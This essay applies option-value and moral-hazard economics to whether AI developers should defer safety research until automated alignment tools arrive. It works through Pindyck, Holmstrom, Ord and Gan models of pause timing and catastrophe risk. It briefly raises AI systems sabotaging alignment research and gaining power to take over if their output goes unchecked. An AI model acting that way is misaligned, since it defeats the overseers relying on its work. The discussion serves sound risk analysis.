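# Waiting for better AI research tools: when deferring safety work is prudent and when it is moral hazard

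## Two questions to ask of a plan to wait: does it help, and who pays if it fails

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. It gets harder as systems become more capable. People can check and correct a weak system's output. A superintelligence, meaning a system that outperforms its overseers at most intellectual tasks, is much harder to check, and a mistake with one may be irreversible. Even for current systems, alignment methods are imperfect, and few people know how to improve them.

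Many in the field therefore hope to hand most of the job to AI systems. This is usually called automated alignment research, and AI systems already do some of it. Joe Carlsmith made the case for it in a long 2025 essay, arguing that human safety researchers will probably fall behind once AI labour speeds up the building of more capable AI. Carlsmith's milestone is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI labour that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so a team that could build the superintelligence unaided could also build an alignment MVP first and use it to go faster. Carlsmith acknowledges that this can fail. People may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad, the AI systems may sabotage the research, or the tool may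 work but developers may give it too little time, computing power or staff.

Researchers who plan to wait put off safety work they could do this year, slowly and at some expense, until they have a tool that does not exist yet. This may be sensible, but it may also be attractive mainly because the people who decide would not suffer most if the tool never came. Economists have long studied both possibilities, mostly in work on forests, factories and fire insurance, and their terms apply here if used with some care.

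### What a choice gains by staying open

Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known or better tools exist. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) brought the idea into environmental economics. Both papers concern steps that cannot be undone. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that an analyst who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages will recommend the irreversible step too often, even when advising someone who does not mind risk.

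Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, boils the argument down to two periods. A planner can develop a tract of land now or later, and learns in between what development and preservation are worth. Write B(1) for the later benefit with development and B(0) for the later benefit without it. A planner who has left the land alone can pick whichever turns out larger. A planner who settles the later choice today has only the averages to go by. The option value is the difference between what the two can expect:

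E[max(B(0), B(1))] − max(E[B(0)], E[B(1)])

The option to wait never has negative value. Suppose preservation is certain to be worth 50, and development is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0. Choosing either one today yields 50 on average. A planner who waits to learn what development is worth gets 100 half the time and 50 the other half, or 75 on average, so the option is worth 25.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book, and Fisher proves that their option value is formally the same as the environmental one. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in Pindyck's earlier paper, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990). A firm can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 this year. Next year the price is equally likely to rise to $150 or fall to $50, and it will then stay there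 permanently. The interest rate is 10 percent. If the firm builds today, its expected profit is $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit is $386 in today's money, so the option to wait is worth $86.

Waiting is not always the right choice. Pindyck's firm should build at once if the factory costs less than $642, because the lost year of sales then outweighs the value of what the firm would learn by waiting. A firm that expects a rival to enter a market with room for only one has little or no time to wait. Fisher says that postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting and can still act on it.

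The case for waiting also depends on where the learning comes from. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land, which *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) calls "independent learning". In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier considers the opposite case, where only an irreversible commitment yields new information, and finds that the argument for holding back can then disappear. Charlier's example is the release of genetically modified organisms. A developer who says that nobody can study the safety of a powerful system without first building it is making this kind of argument, which deserves an answer on its merits.

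Often a trial is better than either committing fully or waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies deciding whether to adopt AI. Each can deploy, wait, or pay a limited cost for a pilot that teaches it something without committing it. The paper also repeats a caution from the management literature that a sequence of decisions is a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act later, a bounded loss in the meantime, and a meaningful decision to make when that time comes. For deferred safety work, the bounded loss needs the most scrutiny. A firm that puts off building a factory loses a year of sales, but if a landlord puts off installing a fire escape while tenants move in, tenants could die in a fire.

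### Whether the danger waits or only the precaution

In AI, building or releasing a dangerous system is the step that resembles felling the forest. Option value is a reason to postpone that step, but it is a reason to postpone safety research only if the dangerous step waits too. If a developer holds back a release until the research is done, waiting for a better research tool does little harm beyond the delay itself. But if the release goes ahead on schedule, postponing the research leaves people exposed to the danger without the protection.

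There is also a respectable argument for waiting, because money spent on precautions may be unrecoverable. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) weighs the irreversible cost of a policy against the irreversible damage it would prevent, and notes that the two "work in opposite directions". In the paper's example, ending the emissions of a pollutant costs society $2 billion, none of it recoverable. Each ton does $20 of harm a year now, and in ten years will do either $10 or $30, with even odds. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favors acting now, for a net gain of $0.5 billion. Waiting ten years, and acting only if the harm proves high, is better by a further $87 million, because there is an even chance of never having to spend the money. Pindyck then halves the rate at which the pollutant decays, from 2 to 1 percent a year, so that the damage lasts longer. In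 that case, acting immediately is better by $162 million.

So the answer depends on quantities, above all on how lasting the damage is. AI safety research seems unlike a $2 billion scrubber programme in this respect. If a later tool makes this year's research redundant, the loss is some salaries and computing time, while the worst outcomes people fear from advanced AI would be permanent. However, Pindyck also finds that greater uncertainty about harm can strengthen the case for waiting. Widening the range of possible harm to $0 or $40, with the average unchanged, raises the gain from waiting to $506 million. A planner who waits will still act if the harm proves high, so the value of waiting depends only on the case where harm proves low and early spending would have been wasted. "We have no idea how bad this could be" is therefore not by itself a reason for early precaution. But the result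 assumes that harm builds up gradually and that society can still act in year ten, so it does not support waiting when disaster could come in year three.

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) ask whether society should take more or less care today if scientists will know more about a risk later. Better knowledge makes later effort more efficient, which favours "learn then act". But a society that plans to adjust later also faces a more variable future and may want to protect itself in advance, which favours "act then learn". In their model, the prospect of scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if prudence, a measure of the urge to save against an uncertain future, is more than twice risk aversion. For the standard utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, that requires a coefficient below one. They describe such conditions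 as restrictive but plausible, so theory alone does not settle whether expected progress justifies taking less care now. Their model also assumes that new information will certainly arrive, though its content is unknown, whereas a promised research tool may not arrive at all.

Even time spent on research adds risk if dangerous work continues in the meantime. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an extra month of research makes later development safer but adds exposure while the lab learns. Despite the hope placed in automation, Carlsmith still calls restraint on AI capabilities "extremely important", because an automated workforce needs time to do the safety work.

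### Moral hazard

Moral hazard means taking less care because another party will bear part of the loss and cannot fully observe or price that choice. The term comes from insurance, where an owner fully insured against fire has less reason to check the wiring. Kenneth Arrow brought it into the economics of medicine in a 1963 article, though only as a peripheral point, according to *From neoclassical theory to mainstream modeling*. In 1968 Mark Pauly argued that insured patients seek more care than they would if they paid for it themselves, and that this is a result "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior" (quoted in Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*). The cost of one patient's extra treatment falls on all the other buyers of the policy, so no single patient has a reason to hold back. Pauly concluded that full insurance may not be desirable even when everyone dislikes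 risk, and Arrow agreed in a reply in the same journal.

The word "moral" in "moral hazard" is misleading, because someone who finds moral hazard in a company's safety plan is describing the company's incentives. The people who wrote the plan may be entirely sincere.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gave the problem a general form. A principal relies on an agent, who chooses how much effort to make. The result depends on both effort and chance. The principal sees the result but not the effort (a "hidden action"), so cannot tell whether a bad result came from idleness or bad luck. If the principal could see the effort, a contract could require it and penalise anything less. Otherwise the agent's pay has to depend on results, which exposes a cautious agent to risk that the principal might have borne more easily. Holmstrom proves that, under fairly general assumptions,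 this compromise leaves the pair worse off than they would be if effort were visible. In one numerical example, a repairman's care determines how long a machine keeps running. Under the best contract that pays on results alone, the repairman makes half the effort that a contract based on observed effort would secure.

Two of Holmstrom's results are relevant to safety plans. First, an insurer that cannot see how careful its customers are should use a deductible to leave them with part of each loss. Second, any additional information about what the agent does, even if imperfect, can make both sides better off, which is the economic case for audits and inspections.

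A deductible raises the cost share, b, which is the fraction of the total loss that the decision-maker would bear if the plan fails. If a house fire would harm nobody but the owner, b is 1 for an uninsured owner and 0 for a fully insured one. Holmstrom notes that moral hazard need not arise when the agent is indifferent to risk, because such an agent can take on all of it. In practice, the agent's wealth limits how much risk it can bear. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay for the harm it may cause.

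Moral hazard can arise without an insurance policy. In *The Basic Analytics of Moral Hazard*, Arnott and Stiglitz show that a model built for insurance also describes employees' incentives and loans to borrowers who can go bankrupt.

### Externalities and other look-alikes

A factory that pollutes a river harms people downstream who have no part in its decisions. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. The factory has no agreement with these people, and it may pollute in plain view. Much of the danger from AI is similar. A developer who releases a system before finishing the safety work endangers people who never bought anything from the company or relied on it. Where no contract or guarantee exists, many economists would call this an externality and consider "moral hazard" a loose use of the term, and on the strict definition they are right.

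The stricter term becomes right once somebody has taken over part of the risk, or has lowered their guard, on the understanding that the developer will be careful. An implied state guarantee does this. If a company expects the government to bail it out after a disaster, its own losses stop at some point, and taxpayers have become its insurers without ever setting a premium. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this "charity hazard" and examines it as one of the distortions that may affect the leading AI developers. (Trout works for an AI underwriting company, and so has an interest in the subject.)

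Relying on a promise can have the same effect. Suppose a legislature drops a licensing rule because developers have promised to complete certain safety research before each release. The legislature is a principal and the developers are its agents, and outsiders can see little of the effort that goes into the research. If the developers reduce that effort because the public would bear most of the damage, this is moral hazard in the full sense, with the promise taking the place of the usual insurance policy.

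Moral hazard and externalities overlap, since Pauly's patient pushes costs onto other policyholders, but their remedies differ. A tax or a liability rule can correct an externality even when everyone's conduct is visible. The parties can also address moral hazard by monitoring the agent, requiring a deductible, or withdrawing the guarantee. As a rough check, if the developer would behave the same without the guarantee or the reliance, there is only an externality.

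Much unwise delay involves neither. A developer may honestly but wrongly believe that the tool will arrive next spring. It would make the same mistake with its own money at stake, so a better forecast would help more than a larger fine. Trout therefore lists overconfidence separately from the distortions caused by capped losses. Deadlines help a procrastinator, who may have the forecast right and bear the whole loss but still put the work off every month because today's effort weighs more than next year's harm.

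People often confuse moral hazard with adverse selection, which concerns what customers are like before they buy insurance. The riskiest customers are the keenest to buy it, and the insurer cannot identify them. A laboratory that seeks cover because it is careless is an example of adverse selection, whereas moral hazard occurs when a careful laboratory becomes less careful once it has cover.

### A worked example

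Some invented figures show how the value of waiting and the cost share interact. A developer will release a system on a fixed date. Safety work done now costs 10 and leaves a 20 percent chance of a loss of 100, so the expected total is 10 + 20 = 30. Waiting for a research tool costs only 2. If the tool arrives in time, which happens with probability q, the chance of the loss falls to 10 percent. If it does not, the release goes ahead with little protection and the chance is 60 percent. The expected total from waiting is

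2 + 10q + 60(1 − q) = 62 − 50q

This is below 30 only if q exceeds 0.64, so society as a whole should wait only if the tool has more than a 64% chance of arriving.

The developer sees other numbers. It pays for the work in full but bears only the fraction b of any loss, so it compares 10 + 20b for working now with 2 + b(60 − 50q) for waiting. It waits whenever

b(40 − 50q) < 8

At q = 0.5 that means whenever b is below about 0.53. Take a developer with a cost share of 0.1. Waiting cuts its own expected cost from 12 to 5.5, and raises everyone else's from 18 to 31.5. The developer gains 6.5, the others lose 13.5, and society is worse off by 7. The lower the cost share, the less likely the tool has to be before the developer prefers to wait:

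| Cost share b | The developer waits if q is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | no minimum: it always waits |

With a cost share below 0.2, the developer waits even if it knows that the tool will never come, so no estimate of q could change its decision. A company that would gain nothing by testing a hopeful forecast can hold it for years, which is one way that moral hazard and honest over-optimism become hard to tell apart from outside.

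At q = 0.7, however, waiting has the lower expected total, 27 against 30, so it is the right decision whoever bears the damage. The developer would also choose to wait whatever share of the damage it would bear, from none to all. A critic could correctly point out that the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, but that wouldn't make the decision wrong.

Waiting can have the lower expected cost even when it makes the loss more likely. At q = 0.7, the overall chance of the loss is 25 percent if the developer waits and 20 percent if it does the work now. Waiting still comes out ahead because it saves 8 in research costs, but unless the developer shares that saving, the people who bear the other nine-tenths of the loss are worse off. Waiting makes the loss less likely only when q is above 0.8. Anyone who thinks cheaper research cannot justify a higher chance of catastrophe would then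 use 0.8 as the threshold instead of 0.64.

The calculation so far holds the release date fixed. Suppose instead that the release waits too, and that if the tool doesn't appear, the developer does the work the old way, at a cost of 10 and with a remaining risk of 20 percent. Waiting now has an expected total of 2 + 10q + 30(1 − q), or 32 − 20q, which is below 30 when q is above 0.1. At q = 0.5 waiting is better by 8, so delaying the release turns it from a poor bet into a good one, as long as the loss to society from the later release is less than 8.

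But the developer has to be willing to do the work by hand if the tool fails to appear. At that point, releasing anyway costs the developer 60b, where b is its cost share, and doing the work first costs it 10 + 20b. Releasing anyway is cheaper when b is below 0.25, even before counting the revenue that a further delay would forgo. Doing the work by hand is therefore not a real fallback unless something binds the developer to it.

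In each of these cases, we can test the plan by asking whether someone who bore the whole loss would also choose it. This means setting b to 1 and keeping the best available estimate of q. That estimate has to come from evidence about the tool, because someone with everything at stake can still be too hopeful. At q = 0.7, the plan to wait passes. At q = 0.5, with the release date fixed, it fails, because a developer who bears a tenth of the loss (b = 0.1) would wait but would start the safety work today if they bore all of it.

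## Postponing a long computation until computers are faster

Moral hazard cannot arise when the person who decides to wait also bears all the consequences of waiting. Astronomers with a long calculation to run are close to this position. In December 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and three other astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out when such a calculation is worth putting off, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. The paper is partly a joke (a footnote gives the writing time as two days, and the text recommends going to the beach), but the mathematics is sound.

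They assume a fixed budget that buys one computer, and they take Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Let L be the number of months that the job would take on a computer bought today. After t months the same money buys a machine 2^(t/18) times as fast, so the job finishes at

T(t) = t + L × 2^(−t/18)

Waiting lengthens the first term and shortens the second. The derivative shows which effect is larger:

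dT/dt = 1 − (ln 2 / 18) × L × 2^(−t/18)

Waiting brings the finish forward only if this is negative at t = 0, which requires L to exceed 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. Put another way, a month's delay cuts the running time by just under 4 percent, and 4 percent of a job is more than a month only if the job is longer than 26 months. Anyone with a shorter job should start at once. For a longer one, setting the derivative to zero gives the best wait:

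t* = 26 × ln(L/26)

By then computers are fast enough to do the job in 26 months, however big it was to begin with. A job of 60 months works out as follows:

| Months of waiting | Months of computing | Finished after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 months |
| 12 | 37.8 | 49.8 months |
| 21.7 (the best wait) | 26 | 47.7 months |
| 36 | 15 | 51 months |
| 52 | 8.1 | 60.1 months |

The best wait saves the astronomer a little over a year, but any start in the next 51 months finishes the job sooner than starting today. The gain shrinks quickly for smaller jobs. In an example from Gottbrath and colleagues, a 41.2-month job is worth delaying by a year but finishes only 3.25 months sooner.

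Some scientists took the rule as practical advice. *Computational Asteroseismology* cites it in a discussion of what to build next. Processor speeds had quadrupled in the short time since the team had finished its parallel computer, and a new machine with only 16 processors could match the old one at a lower price.

The same reasoning applies to training AI models. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) considered a developer who wants as much computation as possible by a fixed deadline. If the tools improve at a continuous rate g per year, the best run lasts 1/g years, so faster improvement shortens the longest run worth starting. (An 18-month doubling time makes g about 0.46, which gives the 26 months again.) Hardware progress alone justified runs of up to 3.6 years, but including better algorithms cut the limit to 1.2 years. Epoch AI, the research group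 that published this analysis, later estimated a limit of 8.6 months, based on algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. This reasoning understandably appeals to safety researchers whose tools improve every few months.

### Why the astronomers can afford to wait

The argument depends on several assumptions, most of which clearly hold for astronomers. One is that the tool improves without any effort from the person waiting. Chip makers have plenty of other customers, so progress continues while a few astronomers wait, but it might not if every customer waited.

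The improvement also has to be predictable. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the waiting calculation and warns that Moore's law "is not a law but an extrapolation" that will fail at some point. For the astronomer, though, a wrong forecast delays the job without preventing it. Suppose the astronomer with the 60-month job waits 21.7 months, and speed doubles every 36 months instead of every 18. The job then finishes after 61 months, one month later than if it had started at once. If computers stop improving altogether, it finishes after 82 months, a loss of 22 months, but the astronomer can still buy today's computer and run the whole job on it.

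The astronomer can also leave the whole computation until the end of the wait, and some people can then finish theirs very quickly. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a lab renting a small share of the available hardware should wait as long as it can, then train briefly on many more chips just before the deadline.

The last two assumptions are that delaying the calculation causes no harm in the meantime, and that the person who chose to wait is the one who gets the result late. In the terms used earlier, b is close to 1, so the decision depends only on whether the forecast is good.

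### Five effects of timing on safety research

Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered when to work on reducing existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he identified one effect that favours late work and four that favour early work.

The reason to work late is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what would help. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer may discover that AI was not the main danger, that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord also mentions that later tools may make the same research easier, which is the astronomers' reason for waiting. For these reasons combined, Ord thought it plausible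 that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth the expected value of the same research done later.

That is a strong claim. If a later tool has a chance q of making today's research redundant, the research keeps roughly 1 − q of its value. Redundancy alone would cut the value to a tenth only if the researcher were 90 percent sure that the tool would arrive in time and someone would use it on this problem. Ord's figure is easier to defend than one based on redundancy alone because it also covers the chance of working on the wrong problem.

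Course setting and self-improvement are both more valuable when done early. If a movement is training the wrong specialists, it wastes more effort each year until it changes direction. A person who takes a degree at 20 has longer to use it than one who takes it at 50, and an organisation that becomes more efficient benefits every year afterwards. Growth means using labour now to obtain more labour later. Money invested in the stock market may buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord suggests that an hour spent recruiting people early on could yield a hundred hours of later work.

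The remaining reason to start early is serial depth, meaning that some work consists of many steps that must be done in order. Builders cannot begin the tenth storey of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth, however many builders there are. Deep research may also be like this. If so, a large workforce in the final year cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least certain of this effect, and noted that examples from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

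Ord concluded that people should spend the following decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. This advice depended on human-level AI being a long way off. In a survey Ord cites, the median expert gave 2040 as the date by which human-level AI was 50 percent likely, and leading AI researchers gave 2050. Ord still allowed for some early technical research where it would show whether a risk was credible, win academic respect for the field, or help with fundraising.

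A commenter replying to the essay in 2014 put more weight on these exceptions. The commenter argued that interesting research attracts people who want to do research and teaches things that planning would not. An astronomer who waits for a faster computer loses neither benefit, because the computation is routine. If safety researchers wait, there may be no field of researchers to use the tool when it arrives.

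### Hedging against early AI

Ord later added a note with another reason for early research, which Owen Cotton-Barratt had pointed out. If nobody knows when the danger will come, it might come early, when fewer people will have worked on it and each extra unit of work will count for more. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a report for the same institute, Cotton-Barratt (2015) turned this argument into two simple models. He defined "soon" as roughly human-level AI within 20 years and "later" as 20 to 70 years away.

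Both models assume that the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of the work put into it, so that the value of one more unit is proportional to 1 divided by the total. In the first model, today's work has no effect on how much others do, and the value of work aimed at AI coming soon, relative to work aimed at AI coming later, is

p × n × r

The factor p is the probability of "soon" divided by that of "later". The factor n compares how relevant today's work would be in each case, and r is the total work the later problem would eventually receive divided by the total for the early one. The median guesses from researchers at the institute were 0.22 for p, 1.5 for n and 10 for r. The product is 3.3, so work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as work aimed at later AI, even though early AI seemed much less likely.

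In the second model, work attracts more work, and the total on each problem keeps growing exponentially. The comparison then depends on p and on the ratio of work already done on the later problem to work already done on the early one. The median guess for that ratio was 3. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work aimed at later AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at early AI. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

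The inputs were rough guesses, most of them made by only five people. Multiplying the lowest guesses in the first model gives about 0.1, while multiplying the highest gives about 150. Forecasts have also changed since 2015. Ord's own forecast, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), has a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, with an 80 percent range from 3 years to 100. Counting 20 years from 2026, that makes "soon" more likely than "later". Even if p is only 1 and the other guesses are unchanged, the first model gives 15 and the second gives 3, so both now favour preparing for early AI. The other guesses are surely out of date too, but they would have to be much lower to reverse this.

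Cook and Corlouer (2022) asked a similar question about money in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35 percent. The actual rate at the time was at most 3 percent.

### Where the comparison with computing fails

Safety research may have a deadline that nobody knows in advance, and waiting leaves less done if that deadline comes early. After 30 months, an astronomer who started the 60-month job at once has done half of it, while one who chose the wait that minimises the time to finish has done just under a third and doesn't catch up until month 38. Some models also add a chance of catastrophe for every month that passes.

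The forecast for AI is also much less reliable. Moore's law had held for decades when the Arizona astronomers relied on it, whereas Ord's range for when transformative AI will arrive spans most of a century. Waiting for a better forecast has little value, because Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events arrive, when only the bluntest responses will be possible.

The progress that produces a better AI researcher also brings closer the systems that the research is supposed to make safe, whereas a faster computer does not make a star harder to model. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) reports Ord's concern that AI may speed up programming and capabilities research more than alignment or governance. In that case, developers would reach each level of capability less prepared than they would have been without AI research tools.

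A late burst of AI labour also requires someone to decide whether to trust the results. An astronomer doesn't face this problem, because they can expect the same program to give the same answer on a new computer. Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in technical AI safety in 2024, told 80,000 Hours that if people check everything the AI systems produce, the work slows down, and if they don't, they may give the systems the power to take over. Solving this problem is itself safety research, and people have to do it before the burst begins.

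Research fields, treaties and institutions take years to build, so that work cannot fit into a burst. Ord accepts that a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 percent of its expected value because AI could arrive first, but he considers that a small discount if the project would otherwise achieve 10 or 100 times as much as a quick one. By contrast, the case for postponing a large experiment is about as good as it was for the astronomers' computation if researchers have already designed the experiment and nobody needs its result for a few years.

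Astronomers who postpone a computation bear the consequences of the delay themselves, at worst a late paper. An AI company that postpones safety work may bear only a small fraction of the harm the delay causes.

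## A year of safety research during rapid AI progress: now or later

A developer whose AI systems are growing more capable runs some risk every month, so safety research that starts late can prevent less of it. But researchers may learn more from a stronger system. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, weighs these effects in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The model has a single planner who counts the whole danger, no matter who would suffer it, so the cost share b is 1. Moral hazard therefore cannot explain any case in which the planner should wait.

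Gan was responding to proposals for slowing AI down. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an effort to "pace" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then offered some tentative proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan lists four. A government could pause work on stronger systems and leave all computing power to customers. It could reserve minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. It could make AI developers use models at least nine months old for their own research. Or it could cap the existential risk from each company, for example at 1 percent a month, with outside assessors judging the risk. The group also estimated that a rival would need about a year to catch up if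 the leaders stopped. Gan therefore assumes the planner has 12 months of delay to use, and asks when to use them.

### Eighteen months of accelerating danger

The scenario runs from AI that can do all of software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. The AI Futures Project judges that, at full speed, this would take 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI along the way. Gan cites lower estimates, from forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100 and from surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower probability would shrink the benefit of every pause, but it would not change the best date to begin one.

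The lab spends half of its computing power on making its systems more capable, 5 percent on safety research and the rest on serving customers. Its computing power doubles every six months and better systems also speed up research, so progress is slow for a year and then very fast. Half of the capability gains come in the last three months, and they bring three quarters of the danger.

Some of the danger grows with time, because a system has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it is in use. The rest comes with each gain in capability, because training a stronger system is risky no matter how slowly the lab does it. A slower lab therefore faces more of the first kind of danger and the same amount of the second. In the scenario, the two kinds of danger are equal when the lab works at full speed.

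Gan expresses both as a hazard rate, the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the rate over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of 1.386.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both kinds of danger in the same proportion:

hazard rate = (h + k × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

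Here h is the danger per month of running the current system, and k is the danger per unit of capability gained. Today's research also protects against every later system, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the remaining danger. At the usual 5 percent share of computing power, S grows by 0.086 a month, so a month of research reduces all later danger by 8.3 percent.

Nobody has measured the last figure, the safety yield of 0.086. Gan inferred it from another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, a guess that regulation through outside assessors and risk caps would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats this regulation as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to have the same effect.

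### The value of a month's pause

Suppose the lab stops improving its systems for a month, continues its safety research, and then resumes the path it was on. The month adds some exposure to the current system, which Gan calls w. It also adds an amount of knowledge, m, which reduces all later danger by about that fraction. If A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, the knowledge prevents m × A of it. The net value of the month is therefore

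v = mA − w

At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. A one-month pause would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent.

Each further month is worth less because earlier months have already reduced the danger. A 12-month pause is worth about 7.5 months at the initial value, and lowers H by 0.875, from 1.386 to 0.511. That gives a probability of 40 percent, because Gan chose the yield to produce that result.

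The same formula shows what happens to the value of a month as the lab moves along its full-speed path:

| Month in which the pause begins | Danger still ahead (A) | Danger of standing still for a month (w) | Value of the month (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.914 | 0.088 | −0.009 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

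A lab that waits to pause has already taken some of the risk that safety research could have reduced, and the system it stops at is more dangerous to keep running. A pause that starts after month 15.9 does more harm than good if safety research stays at its usual level. A lab that also moves its capability researchers' computing power into safety can wait until month 16.7. The move gives it eleven times as much computing power for safety, but it learns only 2.16 times as fast because of diminishing returns.

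### When to take a 12-month pause

The table so far assumes that research is equally productive throughout. Gan next lets research become more productive as systems become more capable. This represents Ord's reason for working late, which is that people understand a problem better when it is close. Gan also lets knowledge gradually lose value, because a method that works on one system may not work on a much stronger one. In each case, the lab pauses capability research for 12 months, moves that effort into safety, and then follows its original path a year late.

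| Yield at the end, compared with the start | Knowledge that survives to the end | Best month to start | Fall in probability if the pause starts at once | Fall if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| 3 times | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| 3 times | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

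If research has a constant yield and its knowledge lasts, an immediate pause cuts the probability from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better. An immediate pause is still best if the yield triples as capability grows. Capability grows little in the first year, so by month 12 research is only about 1.4 times as productive as at the start. A year of concentrated research at the start also removes 89 percent of the danger that follows, so a better method could reduce it only a little further.

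Under the assumptions of the first row, no tool that arrives after month 12 could justify the wait. By then, a lab at full speed has already run a risk of about 15 percent, as much as the total risk with an immediate pause. Even if a perfect tool arrived that month and removed all remaining danger, the lab would have gained nothing by waiting. A perfect tool in month 9 would be worth the wait, since the risk up to then is about 8 percent.

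Fading knowledge makes early work less useful against the most dangerous systems, but by itself it has little effect, moving the best start to month 2.1 for a gain of 0.03 points. A long wait is worthwhile only when the yield triples and half the knowledge fades, and then the probability falls to 27 percent instead of 30.

These dates depend on how quickly AI progresses, and a lab with more time before the dangerous stretch can wait longer. If the same climb takes 36 months, the best start with fading alone is month 21.3, though the gain is still only about one point. With a tripled yield as well, the best start is month 26.1, and the pause cuts the probability by 50.0 points instead of 43.8.

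A cap on monthly risk may force a lab to pause later than is best. Gan applies a cap of 0.15 on the hazard rate to the case with a tripled yield and fading knowledge. A 12-month pause keeps the lab under this cap throughout only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If the lab starts earlier, it forgets too much to keep the risk from its last systems under the cap. The best permitted start, month 13.5, cuts the probability by 43.2 points, slightly less than an immediate pause would, but an immediate pause breaks the cap.

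### Spending early without a pause

A lab can also do more safety research without stopping. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses the same scenario to ask how a lab should spread extra safety work over the 18 months if capability research continues at full speed and the computing power is diverted from serving customers. Customers may lose services worth 11.5 percent of what they would otherwise have received in that time, or about two months' worth.

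If the lab keeps safety research's share of computing power constant, this budget allows a share of 14.8 percent, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. If the lab can change the share in twelve stages, the probability falls to 51.0 percent with the same loss to customers. The best schedule found starts with more than a third of computing power in safety research and returns to the usual 5 percent after about 15 months. A simpler plan, which devotes about a quarter of computing power to safety for the first 12 months and 5 percent from then on, achieves most of this gain and lowers the probability to 52.1 percent.

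In this model, early safety work is better partly because early knowledge protects against more of the danger. It also takes less value from customers, because each percentage point of computing power is worth more to them later, when the lab has more computing power in total and its models are better. Rising productivity can favour later safety work only if the yield of that work rises more than 3.16-fold over the period. (The figure is the square root of ten, because the quality of the service rises tenfold and its value to customers rises with the square root of quality.) Even a larger rise may not be enough, because it must also outweigh the other reasons for starting early.

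The 3.16 threshold therefore depends partly on the value of lost services to customers. A planner who cared only about safety would need a different threshold.

### If the yield rises much further

In both papers, Gan tests increases in the yield of at most threefold, just below the level at which a reversal becomes possible. People who hope to automate alignment research expect a much larger increase. A lab could run many copies of Carlsmith's "alignment MVP", each as good as the best human experts, and together they would probably more than triple the rate of learning.

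The baseline also leaves out the astronomers' reason for waiting. It assumes that the speed of safety research depends on its share of computing power, not the amount. A safety team with 5 percent of the total learns no faster in month 18 than in month 0, even though it has eight times as much computing power by then. This assumption may be right for work that depends on careful thought, but it seems wrong for large experiments.

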